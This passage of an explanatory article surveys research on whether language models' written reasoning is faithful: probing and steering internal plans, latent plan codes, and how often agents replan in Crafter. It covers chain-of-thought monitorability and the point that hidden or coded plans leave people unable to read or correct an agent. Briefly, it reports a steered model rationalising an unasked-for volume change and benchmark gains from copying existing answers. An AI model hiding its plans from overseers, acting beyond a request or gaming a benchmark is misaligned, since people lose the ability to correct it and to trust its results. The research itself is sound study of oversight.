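This inequality does not require *PA* to be readable. The researchers call the idea speculative, and so far it restates that added text helps without explaining which text helps or why.

Their argument covers the thoughts an agent writes between actions, but they make an exception for tool calls. A web browser or household simulator has to be able to interpret the commands it receives, and the effects of those commands may be irreversible.

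*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends the opposite, that researchers work to make reasoning valid. It defines a valid trace as one whose steps are correct under the problem's rules and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. A single wrong step can do damage when an agent acts on it, even if the final answer is right. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position, that the text is an important part of the process that produces the answer, and can sometimes be read as logical steps, but is not a faithful explanation of the model's computation. The maze results fit this view better than either extreme.

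### Swapped records in arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap with a task that can be made harder. Three of its contributors also worked on the position paper. The study used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answers zero would get about 15%.

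| Records in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model averaged 81.7%, below the 87.6% scored by the model that wrote no record. Both averages are high because the models did well on short problems. At 15 operations, the swapped model was barely better than always answering zero, while the model trained on correct records was almost perfect.

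Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes gave a different result because an unfamiliar maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size, while a longer arithmetic problem requires more steps in sequence. Their explanation fits the idea that written steps matter most when a calculation is too long for a single forward pass, but it doesn't explain why swapped records helped so much in the original maze experiment, where the model trained on solutions alone did badly.

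The scrambled records show that text can be useful even when parts of it are invalid. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model never wrote a record that passed the checker, but it answered 74.9% of the 15-operation problems correctly, three times as many as the model without records. The later sentences remained intact and presumably accounted for much of the improvement.

Even the model trained only on correct records sometimes gave a right answer after an invalid derivation. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. The problems use only the numbers 0 to 22, so a wrong quantity often has the same value as the right one, or the model later multiplies the mistake by zero. These coincidences account for 353 of the 750 such answers at 23 operations, and the checker couldn't parse the records for most of the rest.

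In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) measured separately what a model learns from example records and from later reinforcement learning. They planted realistic errors in worked solutions to school math problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model on these solutions. Accuracy was 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, and 43.6% when the solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised both to about 60%. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was 69.3% when the model started from eight very short examples with wrong sums, and 35% when it started without any examples.

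Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly teach the form of a solution and that reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. If so, errors in the examples do little lasting harm because the model later learns to write better steps. The result shows that training examples don't have to be correct, but it doesn't show that the content of the final model's reasoning is unimportant.

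### Larger models

In experiments, larger pretrained models also tolerate flawed reasoning, but the flaws are milder than a swapped record. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned several models on reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and they stayed competitive with models trained on reasoning that ended in correct answers. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound steps, so the models may have learned from those. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed all the prose from models' chains of thought and shuffled the remaining lines. The models still reached 83% accuracy, but they needed the numbers and the stated answer.

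The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* argues that researchers overstate the case against written reasoning by choosing tasks a model can do without it. The arithmetic results support this, since the swapped model did well only on problems short enough to solve without a written record.

In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), researchers on both sides of the debate said that negative findings from small models may not apply to the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed Apple's puzzle results as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models. He also said that an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open problem in geometry reasoned as a human would, and that anyone could read its published chain of thought. But OpenAI had published a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI,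 Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw reasoning private, so outside researchers can't check it line by line as they can with a maze record.

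## Looking for the plan inside the model

In the maze experiments, some models found the right path after writing an invalid record of the search. Perhaps those models planned the path in their activations, and the written search had little effect on it. Researchers can test this by looking for plans in the activations. They have found short-range plans, such as the rhyme for the end of a line of verse. On tasks with many dependent steps, they have found little evidence that the activations encode the outcome before the model has written out the steps.

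### How a probe works

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model has computed for one token after one layer. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, each hidden state contains 5,376 numbers. A probe is a small network that takes a hidden state and predicts something about the text to come, such as a later word or the final answer. To train one, researchers run the model on many problems, save its hidden states and pair each with what the model went on to write. The model itself doesn't change. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

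*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the probe also predicts well on new problems, the hidden states contain information about later text.

That information isn't necessarily a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model doesn't need to plan to continue the series.

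The model may also never use the information. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this with rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the hidden state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the most effective layer switched 63% of second lines to the new rhyme. In the other two models it switched almost none, although replacing the hidden state at the first line's rhyme word worked well. Those models apparently get the rhyme from that word when they need it and don't use the information at the line break. The test used only five pairs of poems, but the difference between the models is very large.

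A probe trained to find the final answer may also pick up the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

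### Odd or even?

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for plans in hidden states across twelve tasks, from general-knowledge questions to competition math. Their method, Tele-Lens, adjusts a hidden state with a small trained network and passes the result through the model's output layer, so it can predict any token the model could write. They trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens and the final answer, and a variant to estimate the total length of the reasoning.

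Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote roughly a tenth as much reasoning as Qwen3. They treat its planning as an upper bound on how far ahead a model can plan in these tasks, because its reasoning was more direct.

The clearest result comes from parity, the task of saying whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times. Suppose the digits are 3, 7, 7, 1, 7 and the question is about the 7s. A model that counts in writing gets 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, so the answer is odd. After the fourth digit the count is 2, and the last digit decides the answer. That digit is already in the prompt, so a model that computed one step ahead would already have the answer. The table shows the probe's score for the correct answer near the end of the count, in percent, where guessing would give 50.

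| Digits left to count | Task-trained Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | – |
| 2 | 51 | 52 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 0 | 97 | 94 |

With one digit left, the probe did no better than chance. When the task was deciding whether two points lie on the same loop of arrows, the probe likewise couldn't detect the answer until the model had traced a complete path or loop. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than guessing on either task.

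A probe can fail even when the information is present in another form. In this case, the same method easily recovered the answer once the count was finished, so the method can detect answers.

But a model may have a plan without having the answer, just as a person can decide to count the 7s without knowing the total. On parity, the first hidden states did predict how long the reasoning would be, and the probe could predict later tokens further ahead than on most tasks. Xu and colleagues explain the length result as a shortcut, since a longer list of digits takes longer to count. Length predictions were poor on the loop task, where the length depends on the route between the two points. Their explanation is convincing for length, but parity may require no more of a plan than "count the next digit", and none of the three probes tests for a procedure directly.

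On tasks with less regular reasoning, the probes could predict tokens only a short way ahead. For the task-trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined after that. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B at every distance.

### Early guesses on easier questions

On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the hidden states at the start of the reasoning already carried a rough guess at the final answer. Xu and colleagues argue that the guess doesn't come from a worked-out plan, because on almost every task it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told not to reason. This comparison is not decisive, because a small probe may recover only part of what the model has computed.

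Han and colleagues also found a strong early signal in Qwen3-8B. On general-knowledge questions, their probe predicted the final answer well above chance before the model had mentioned any of the options. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was detecting the answer the model would give rather than the correct one.

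Xu and colleagues used the early guess to save computation. If the probe was confident enough after five tokens of reasoning, they turned the reasoning off and had the model answer immediately. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems. Averaged over all twelve tasks, it skipped only 2.8% of problems, so accuracy had little room to fall, and it fell by 0.03 percentage points. The task-trained model skipped 13.3% and lost 0.47 points.

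### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence for planning inside a language model comes from poetry. In a 2025 experiment described in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Haiku's second line compared hunger to "a starving rabbit", and the activations at the line break contained components for "rabbit" before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed these components, Haiku often wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a component for "green", the line ended in a word that didn't rhyme. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

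Maar and colleagues distinguish two parts of such a plan. In forward planning, the model represents a later word before reaching it. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the later word. A poet who improvises a line and looks for a rhyme only at the last word does neither.

They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method than Anthropic's. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and calculated

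*s* = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

They then added *s*, called a steering vector, to the activations at one token at the end of the first line. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed without steering.

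Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. To test whether those words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they chose a word with the new rhyme at nearly the same rate.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with one billion parameters, but their evidence for long-range planning covers fewer models. In most models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, where it may just make the model treat the line as ending in a different word. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result.

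Hanna and Ameisen also steered Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters toward new rhymes. The larger ones switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But a steered model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line's words as after its own new wording, so the new wording didn't make the rhyme easier to reach. They did find planning over short phrases, such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme forward matter mostly toward the end of the line. The two studies disagree about how general backward planning is, but both find it mainly over the last few words.

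The clearest example of a short plan is choosing an article to fit the next word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". Of the models Hanna and Ameisen analyzed, only the largest did this consistently. Its activations represented "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing that representation made "an" less likely. In smaller models that got the article wrong, strengthening the representation often helped them get it right.

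### Why a model can plan a rhyme but not a count

The model can settle on "rabbit" in one forward pass because any word that fits the rhyme will do, and everything it needs is in the line it has just read. A parity problem has only one correct answer, which depends on every digit. In a network that does a limited number of steps per pass, one would expect the rhyme to appear early and the parity answer late.

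How far a model can look ahead also depends on the task and the training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text generated by a grammar looked only a short way ahead, while models trained to find paths looked further. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models to find paths through networks of points without writing any steps. These models learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested they could, but still well short of 15 steps. In another study, small models had learned to plan 15 steps ahead when the training gradually became more difficult.

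Some agents seem to have a rough idea of their upcoming actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B predicted the agent's next action 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another probe roughly estimated how many actions remained. Hidden states from after the written reasoning were better for predicting up to four actions, while those from before it were better for five or more. Writing may have focused the model on its immediate move and weakened a vague longer plan.

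*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the opposing view that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. The early guesses and planned rhymes support this for short computations. Parity is a counterexample because the decisive part happens as the model writes.

### Changing a decision and changing a plan

A single decision can be easy to find and change. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision before the models had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its strongest setting, a steering vector then reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the change.

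The written reasoning often justified the new decision. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote that the user might mean the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. This shows that the direction the probe found can influence the decision, but not that the decision came before the reasoning, because the researchers kept applying the vector while the model wrote.

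Changing a multi-step solution is harder. In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues took the hidden state from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate and inserted it just before the model named another. The model wrote the inserted candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

People who want to direct an agent by editing its activations may not find a complete plan there to edit. They can alter a rhyme or a yes-or-no decision at the point where the model represents it. But if the model works out step 20 only after writing step 19, step 20 can't be edited at the start. Even a written plan may affect the activations only briefly. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) swapped the written plans of ALFWorld agents and found that the effect on their hidden states was about four times smaller at the second action than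 at the first. The agents may still have been following the plans, but the result suggests that one early intervention won't direct a long task.

### Plans in a learned code

Developers can also train a model to write plans that aren't in ordinary language. Chen and Niu (2026), in *iCLP*, did this in three stages:

1. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, split correct solutions to math and programming problems into steps and summarized the plan behind each step in a short sentence.
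2. A second network learned to compress each sentence into six codes from a set of 2,048, from which a decoder had to reconstruct the sentence.
3. They added the codes to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 models and trained them to write six codes before each step, followed by the step itself in words.

The table shows the percentage of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved. Coconut is a method that moves the reasoning steps from words into activations.

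| Method | MATH | GSM8K (school math) | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.8 | 85.4 | 15.8 |
| Trained with plans in words | 57.4 | 87.3 | 19.4 |
| Coconut | 65.8 | 88.9 | 22.4 |
| iCLP | 74.3 | 90.1 | 26.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 83.7 | 91.7 | 19.2 |

Coded plans beat written plans on all three, and reinforcement learning did even better on math. Chen and Niu suggest that codes help because they leave out details specific to one problem, where a written plan can go wrong. They also report that iCLP used 10% fewer tokens on average than ordinary step-by-step prompting, but their figures are mixed. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model used 301 tokens per question with iCLP and 247 without it, while on a set of theorem problems it used slightly fewer with iCLP.

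Chen and Niu say that their method keeps the reasoning interpretable because the steps remain in words. A reader can still check each step, but can no longer read the model's plan before the step is taken. When the plan is in words, a person can spot a bad idea before the model acts on it, rewrite it, or notice that the next step doesn't follow it. A person can't do any of this with six code numbers unless they are translated. The decoder from the second stage could translate them, but it was trained to interpret the codes before the Qwen models began using them. If later training changed how a model used a code, the decoder would still produce a fluent sentence, but that sentence might be wrong.

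## A survival game: how often to plan, and when people can direct the agent

A person can rewrite an agent's plan only if the agent writes one in words, and writing plans takes tokens and time. An agent that strictly follows ReAct writes a thought before every action, even when its last plan still holds. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025, revised 2026), Paglieri and colleagues asked whether agents do better when they plan less often. They compared fixed planning schedules, trained a small model to choose when to plan, and then had people write its plans.

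Most of the experiments used Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The player explores a two-dimensional world, gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights zombies and skeletons, and has to eat and sleep to stay alive. The game has 17 actions and 22 achievements, and the usual score is the share of achievements the player unlocks in a game. Collecting a diamond is among the hardest because it takes an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, coal, and a crafting table and furnace close together. Software describes the nearby terrain and creatures to the language model in words and turns its reply into a move.

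Crafter generates a new map for every game, and its world changes on its own. A plan to mine iron can become a bad one because a skeleton appears or the player is starving, even though every action so far has worked.

### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues compare what a new plan would gain with what it would cost. They define the planning advantage as

*A* = *V*(new plan) − *V*(current plan)

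where *V* is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows that plan. Replanning pays when

*A* > *C*(tokens) + *C*(delay) + *C*(instability)

Writing a plan uses tokens and takes time. The delay does no harm in Crafter, where the game waits for the next action, but a robot's surroundings keep changing while it plans. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes agents whose planning prompts grow as observations and failures accumulate, which makes each new plan slower to write. Its solution is to give every planning call a token budget and a deadline. Replanning can also make an agent's behavior unstable, because a language model may write a different plan each time and so abandon half-finished work when nothing has changed.

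Suppose each achievement is worth one point and making a new plan loses the agent 0.2 points in total. The agent is walking east to mine iron when a zombie blocks the way. It can now expect 2.5 more points if it keeps going, or 3.0 if it first retreats and makes a sword. The planning advantage is the difference, 0.5 points, so replanning gains the agent a net 0.3 points. If the way were clear, a new plan might raise the expected reward only from 3.0 to 3.05, and replanning would lose a net 0.15 points.

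The same reasoning applies to fixed schedules. Plans become less useful as the situation changes, which Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. Suppose a plan is perfect at first and then costs the agent 0.025 points per step for every step of its age. An agent that replans every *k* steps loses an average of

0.2/*k* + 0.025(*k* − 1)/2

points per step. That is 0.2 points if it plans at every step, about 0.09 if it plans every 4 steps, and 0.2 again if it plans every 16. These numbers are invented, but they show how an interval in between can be best. The best interval also depends on the kind of plan. "Look for iron in the east" stays useful longer than a list of exact moves, but it gives less guidance.

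An agent can't calculate the planning advantage exactly, because it would have to know how both plans would turn out. It needs a rule of thumb, or training that teaches it when a new plan tends to help.

### Planning on a fixed schedule

Paglieri and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B play 100 games of Crafter on each of several planning schedules, without training it on the game. The model never planned, planned at every step, or planned every *k* steps and followed its latest plan in between. It scored 0.343 with no plans, 0.379 with a plan every four steps and 0.349 with a plan at every step. It produced about 38,800 output tokens when it planned at every step, 11,500 when it planned every four steps and 560 when it never planned.

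The score counts only progress in the game, so a penalty for using more tokens can't explain why constant planning did worse. Paglieri and colleagues blame instability, and suggest that the longer context may also have distracted the model from the most important information.

They found more direct evidence of instability in a graph-search task they designed. The agent moves through a network of points, sees only the connections near its position, and has to find a target. The researchers counted how often it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, and they reached the target less often than agents that planned occasionally. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. Occasional planning seems to keep the agent moving in one direction, while constant planning lets it keep changing course. But an agent that can't find the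 target also has more reason to turn back, so the counts don't prove that frequent replanning caused the failures.

In Crafter, the differences between schedules were small. The gap between 0.379 and 0.349 is about two thirds of one achievement per game. The patterns also differed in other models. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. In graph search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plans or with a plan every 16 steps, which almost always meant a single plan at the start. Gemini also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned for thinking and calling tools.

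The results suggest that planning at every step is a poor default for these models. They give weaker support to Paglieri and colleagues' broader claim that every environment tested has a "Goldilocks" zone, an intermediate planning frequency that works best, because Gemini did as well in graph search with no plan at all.

### Rules for when to replan

The simplest alternative to a schedule is to tell the model to plan only when necessary. Paglieri and colleagues tried this, but the models often planned either always or never. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, had similar trouble when Cheng and colleagues tested it with a version of ReAct meant to produce only occasional thoughts. In a game of science experiments, the model wrote 2,126 reasoning tokens per task with this version, compared with 2,210 with ordinary ReAct. On questions that required searching for information, it wrote 74% more than with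 ordinary ReAct.

Asking a second model to make the decision didn't help much either. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested four ways to decide when an agent that works with a partner should replan:

| When the agent replans | Plans revised per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner does something unexpected | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
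| The partner finishes a step or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| A separate language model says so | 119 | 1,480 |

The rewards are within about 4% of each other, so nearly all the extra replanning was wasted. The surprise-based rule fits the idea of planning advantage, because a partner's unexpected action is a sign that the current plan rests on a wrong assumption.

A failed action is an even simpler signal to replan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agents that answer questions by searching databases or Wikipedia. One kind chose a single search at a time, while the other wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a search failed. Accuracy was about the same in most of the 20 comparisons, and the agents with complete plans usually read a third to half as many tokens.

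There were large exceptions in both directions. Qwen3-235B scored 9.8 percentage points higher on the Wikipedia questions when it chose one search at a time, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points lower that way on two of the database benchmarks. Gemini often got stuck repeating itself when it chose one search at a time. It made the same search at least twice in 45.5% of the Wikipedia tasks, compared with 5.9% when it wrote complete plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out all the remaining steps pushes the model to change its approach.

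Replanning after failures suits these tasks because the database stays the same while the agent works. But in Crafter, a player can starve even if every step of a mining plan succeeds. Otani and colleagues likewise expect step-by-step planning to remain useful in tasks that involve exploration or rapid change.

### Teaching a small model when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan. In the first stage, it learned from 1,024 games played by the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which planned every 2 to 12 steps. The researchers used 16 prompts to get different kinds of plans from the larger model, such as choosing the next subgoal or finding missing information.

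The researchers then replaced all these prompts with a single instruction to write a plan if the agent has none or its plan is outdated, and otherwise just to act. The same instruction was therefore followed by a plan in some training examples and by an action alone in others. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same games with the plans deleted.

In the second stage, the model played Crafter itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to achievements. The researchers also tried this stage without the first. The table compares the resulting agents with the untrained 70-billion-parameter model with its best planning schedule.

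| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 8B, examples only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, examples only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
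| 8B, both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without examples, the agent that could plan wrote more than 20 times as much as the one that couldn't, but learned less. With examples, planning raised the final score from 0.298 to 0.387. Paglieri and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behavior the model already shows. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model played worse the more it planned, so it probably produced few good plans to reinforce.

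The comparison may somewhat overstate the value of plans. The model trained without plans copied the actions of a player that had written them, so its training data included the player's choices but not the reasons for them. A model trained on games played without plans might have done better.

The fully trained agent wrote 85% fewer tokens than the model almost nine times its size and scored slightly higher, but the gap was less than a fifth of an achievement per game, so the two were practically tied. The large model had no training on Crafter. The result shows that training on one game can make up for a model's much smaller size, and that the trained agent needs few written plans to play at this level.

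### What happened to the plans

The agent completed few of its plans quickly. Paglieri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review plans from 100 games, and it classified 20% of them as completed within 15 steps, up from 16% before reinforcement learning. The 15-step limit understates how many plans the agent completed, since the agent went an average of 23 steps between plans.

An unfinished plan isn't always a failure, because the agent may have had a good reason to drop it. GPT-5 mini rated the agent's replanning as justified in 41% of cases, up from 35%. Paglieri and colleagues add this 41% to the 20% of plans that the agent completed. But GPT-5 mini was also instructed to count a new plan as justified if the agent had completed the old one, so the two groups may overlap. Between 39% and 59% of plans were therefore neither completed in time nor replaced for a good reason.

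In one game, the agent was short of food, so it sensibly switched its plan to finding some, and returned to making tools once it had eaten. In another, it planned to collect iron and make an iron pickaxe, and correctly included the need for a furnace in its plan. It collected the iron but then tried to make the pickaxe with no furnace in reach.

Comparing an agent's plans with a person's doesn't reliably show how good the agent's plans are either. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents wrote new plans after exploring a website. The share of perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, yet the agents completed more of their subgoals. The new plans presumably suited the website better because the agents had seen it.

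### Larger models and a harder game

Stronger models now play Crafter much better without training on it. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 49.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Paglieri and colleagues' best agent scored 38.7% on the same scale.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that planning frequency is a fairly small part of the problem. Qwen2.5-32B scored 17.3% when it wrote a chain of thought and 19.6% when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error for ten games. The researchers then gave it files for notes, and it scored 25.0%. After Claude repeatedly reviewed Qwen's games and improved the instructions and the layout of the files, it scored 47.3%. No planning schedule improved Llama-3.3-70B's score by nearly as much, although this comparison is between different models.

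*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested recent OpenAI models on Craftax, a successor to Crafter with nine floors to explore. In one setup, the model saw the conversation so far, and in the other it had a written memory with a plan, lessons and the locations of landmarks. A separate call to the model updated this memory every five steps and after important events, such as reaching a new floor.

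With only the conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped improving at about 11% of the maximum reward, however much it reasoned per turn. With the memory, it reached 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Another version, GPT-5.6 Luna, did better without the memory. Each average covers only five games. The memory setup also included a longer game guide written in advance, so it's unclear how much of Sol's gain came from updating the plan.

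The way the software presented the game mattered more. With the memory and a high reasoning setting, Sol scored 11.4% when the software showed the surroundings as a grid of symbols and 0.3% when it gave them as a list of coordinates. OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra scored 51.4% in a single game with the grid and the memory.

### Following a person's plans

Paglieri and colleagues' agent has only one plan in its context at a time, because each new plan replaces the last. A person can therefore direct the agent by replacing its plan with a different one. In one game, a person told the agent to fight a skeleton to the east and then collect the iron. The person's next plan told it to walk into a cave and block the entrance with a stone to survive the night. The agent did so, although no agent had built such a shelter in training.

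In the most successful game, a person guided the agent to a diamond with four plans:

1. Go east and look for iron.
2. Go north and then west to find a place for a crafting table and a furnace.
3. Place the table, and put the furnace close to it.
4. Make an iron pickaxe, then move east and collect the diamond.

No agent had collected a diamond on its own. The fourth plan requires a furnace, which the agent forgot in the failed game when it tried to make a pickaxe without one. This time, the person had already made sure there was a furnace. The agent could evidently carry out all the steps but had trouble putting them in order and checking that each was possible.

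The researchers report that the agent needed both stages of training to follow plans this well. The untrained model and the one trained only on examples strayed from the plans more often and made more mistakes in combat.

The agent found the diamond after about 20 guided attempts, so guidance made success possible but not reliable. The researchers ran each unguided agent 100 times. If one success were placed at random among 20 guided games and 100 unguided ones, it would land in the guided group one time in six. Luck is less likely than that suggests, because the unguided agents presumably also played many games during training without finding a diamond. But one success is too few to estimate how often a guided agent would find one.

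The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the written plans from the effect of the person choosing when to send them. The person watched the game and could send a new plan whenever something changed, but the agent was supposed to learn when to make a new plan. A fixed set of plans written before the game would have tested how well the agent follows instructions with less help from the person.

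A person doesn't have to write the whole plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a user study of an interface that lets people comment on a selected part of a model's plan or change the plan's overall structure.

Written plans direct software agents less reliably. In Liu and colleagues' study of bug-fixing agents, repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations of the plan and raised the success rate, which suggests that the plan's influence fades as the context fills up. But adding sensible steps early in the plan could lower the success rate, especially when they didn't fit how the model usually worked. Agents also followed plans less closely on a harder set of bugs.

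The Crafter agent may have been easier to direct because it was trained to act on whatever plan was in its context. The software agents had learned their own workflows in training, and these could conflict with the plan. Even so, the Crafter agent's instructions allow it to replace any plan it considers outdated, including one that a person wrote.

The guided games tested only helpful plans. Paglieri and colleagues think that guiding agents with plans could make them safer, since a person can read a plan and correct it. But an agent that reliably follows the plan it is given might follow a harmful or mistaken one just as reliably. The ALFWorld agent, for example, followed a false hint.

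### When the agent stops writing plans

During training, Paglieri and colleagues also tried subtracting a small penalty, 0.001 or 0.005, from the agent's reward for each token of planning. The agent then planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. In earlier attempts, which also penalized invalid actions and long replies, agents often stopped planning altogether.

The researchers suggest that the trained agent had moved its planning into its weights. Agents that never saw plans in training ended up with much lower scores, which fits this idea. Plans may help an agent learn good behavior that it can later produce without them. But the researchers measured only the agent's text and score, so they can't rule out that it learned good reactions to common situations, such as drinking when water is near, without planning ahead in any form.

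Cheng and colleagues' trained agent was more selective about when to skip reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it acted without new reasoning on 70% of turns in the game of science experiments, 56% on WebShop and 52% in a set of simulated apps, but on only 6% when searching for answers to questions. When it did reason in the science game, it wrote about twice as much per turn as before. It had apparently learned to reason mainly about the harder decisions.

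These savings depended on the training method. With ordinary reinforcement learning in the second stage, the agent's reasoning on WebShop more than doubled. Another variant wrote 124 tokens per task on WebShop, compared with 535 for the main version, but succeeded on 46.0% of tasks instead of 53.4%. In the science game, the same variant wrote less than half as much as the main version and did about equally well, so how much reasoning an agent can skip without doing worse depends on the task.

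An agent that plans silently uses less compute but is harder to direct. Paglieri and colleagues argue that written plans remain necessary so that people can direct the agent, even when it plays equally well without them. A developer could still insert a person's plan into the context of an agent that has stopped writing its own. We can't tell from the diamond experiment whether such an agent would follow the plan, because the agent that found the diamond had learned to write plans and act on them. It was also a small model tested in a single game, and a larger model with stronger tendencies of its own might respond differently.

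## Software agents: what more reasoning buys and what it costs

How long an agent reasons each time it plans is a separate choice from how often it plans. Most companies that sell reasoning models leave this choice to the user, through a reasoning effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. A higher level makes the model spend more computation on reasoning. In an agent, it can also change how much the model plans and how many tools it uses. The user pays for every reasoning token, including those the company keeps hidden, and has to pick a level before knowing how hard the task is.

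Software work is good for testing the effort setting because automated tests can show whether the agent succeeded. Higher effort often helps, but the gain varies greatly between models. On one coding benchmark, much of the gain seems to have come from copying existing answers.

### Two warnings from 2025

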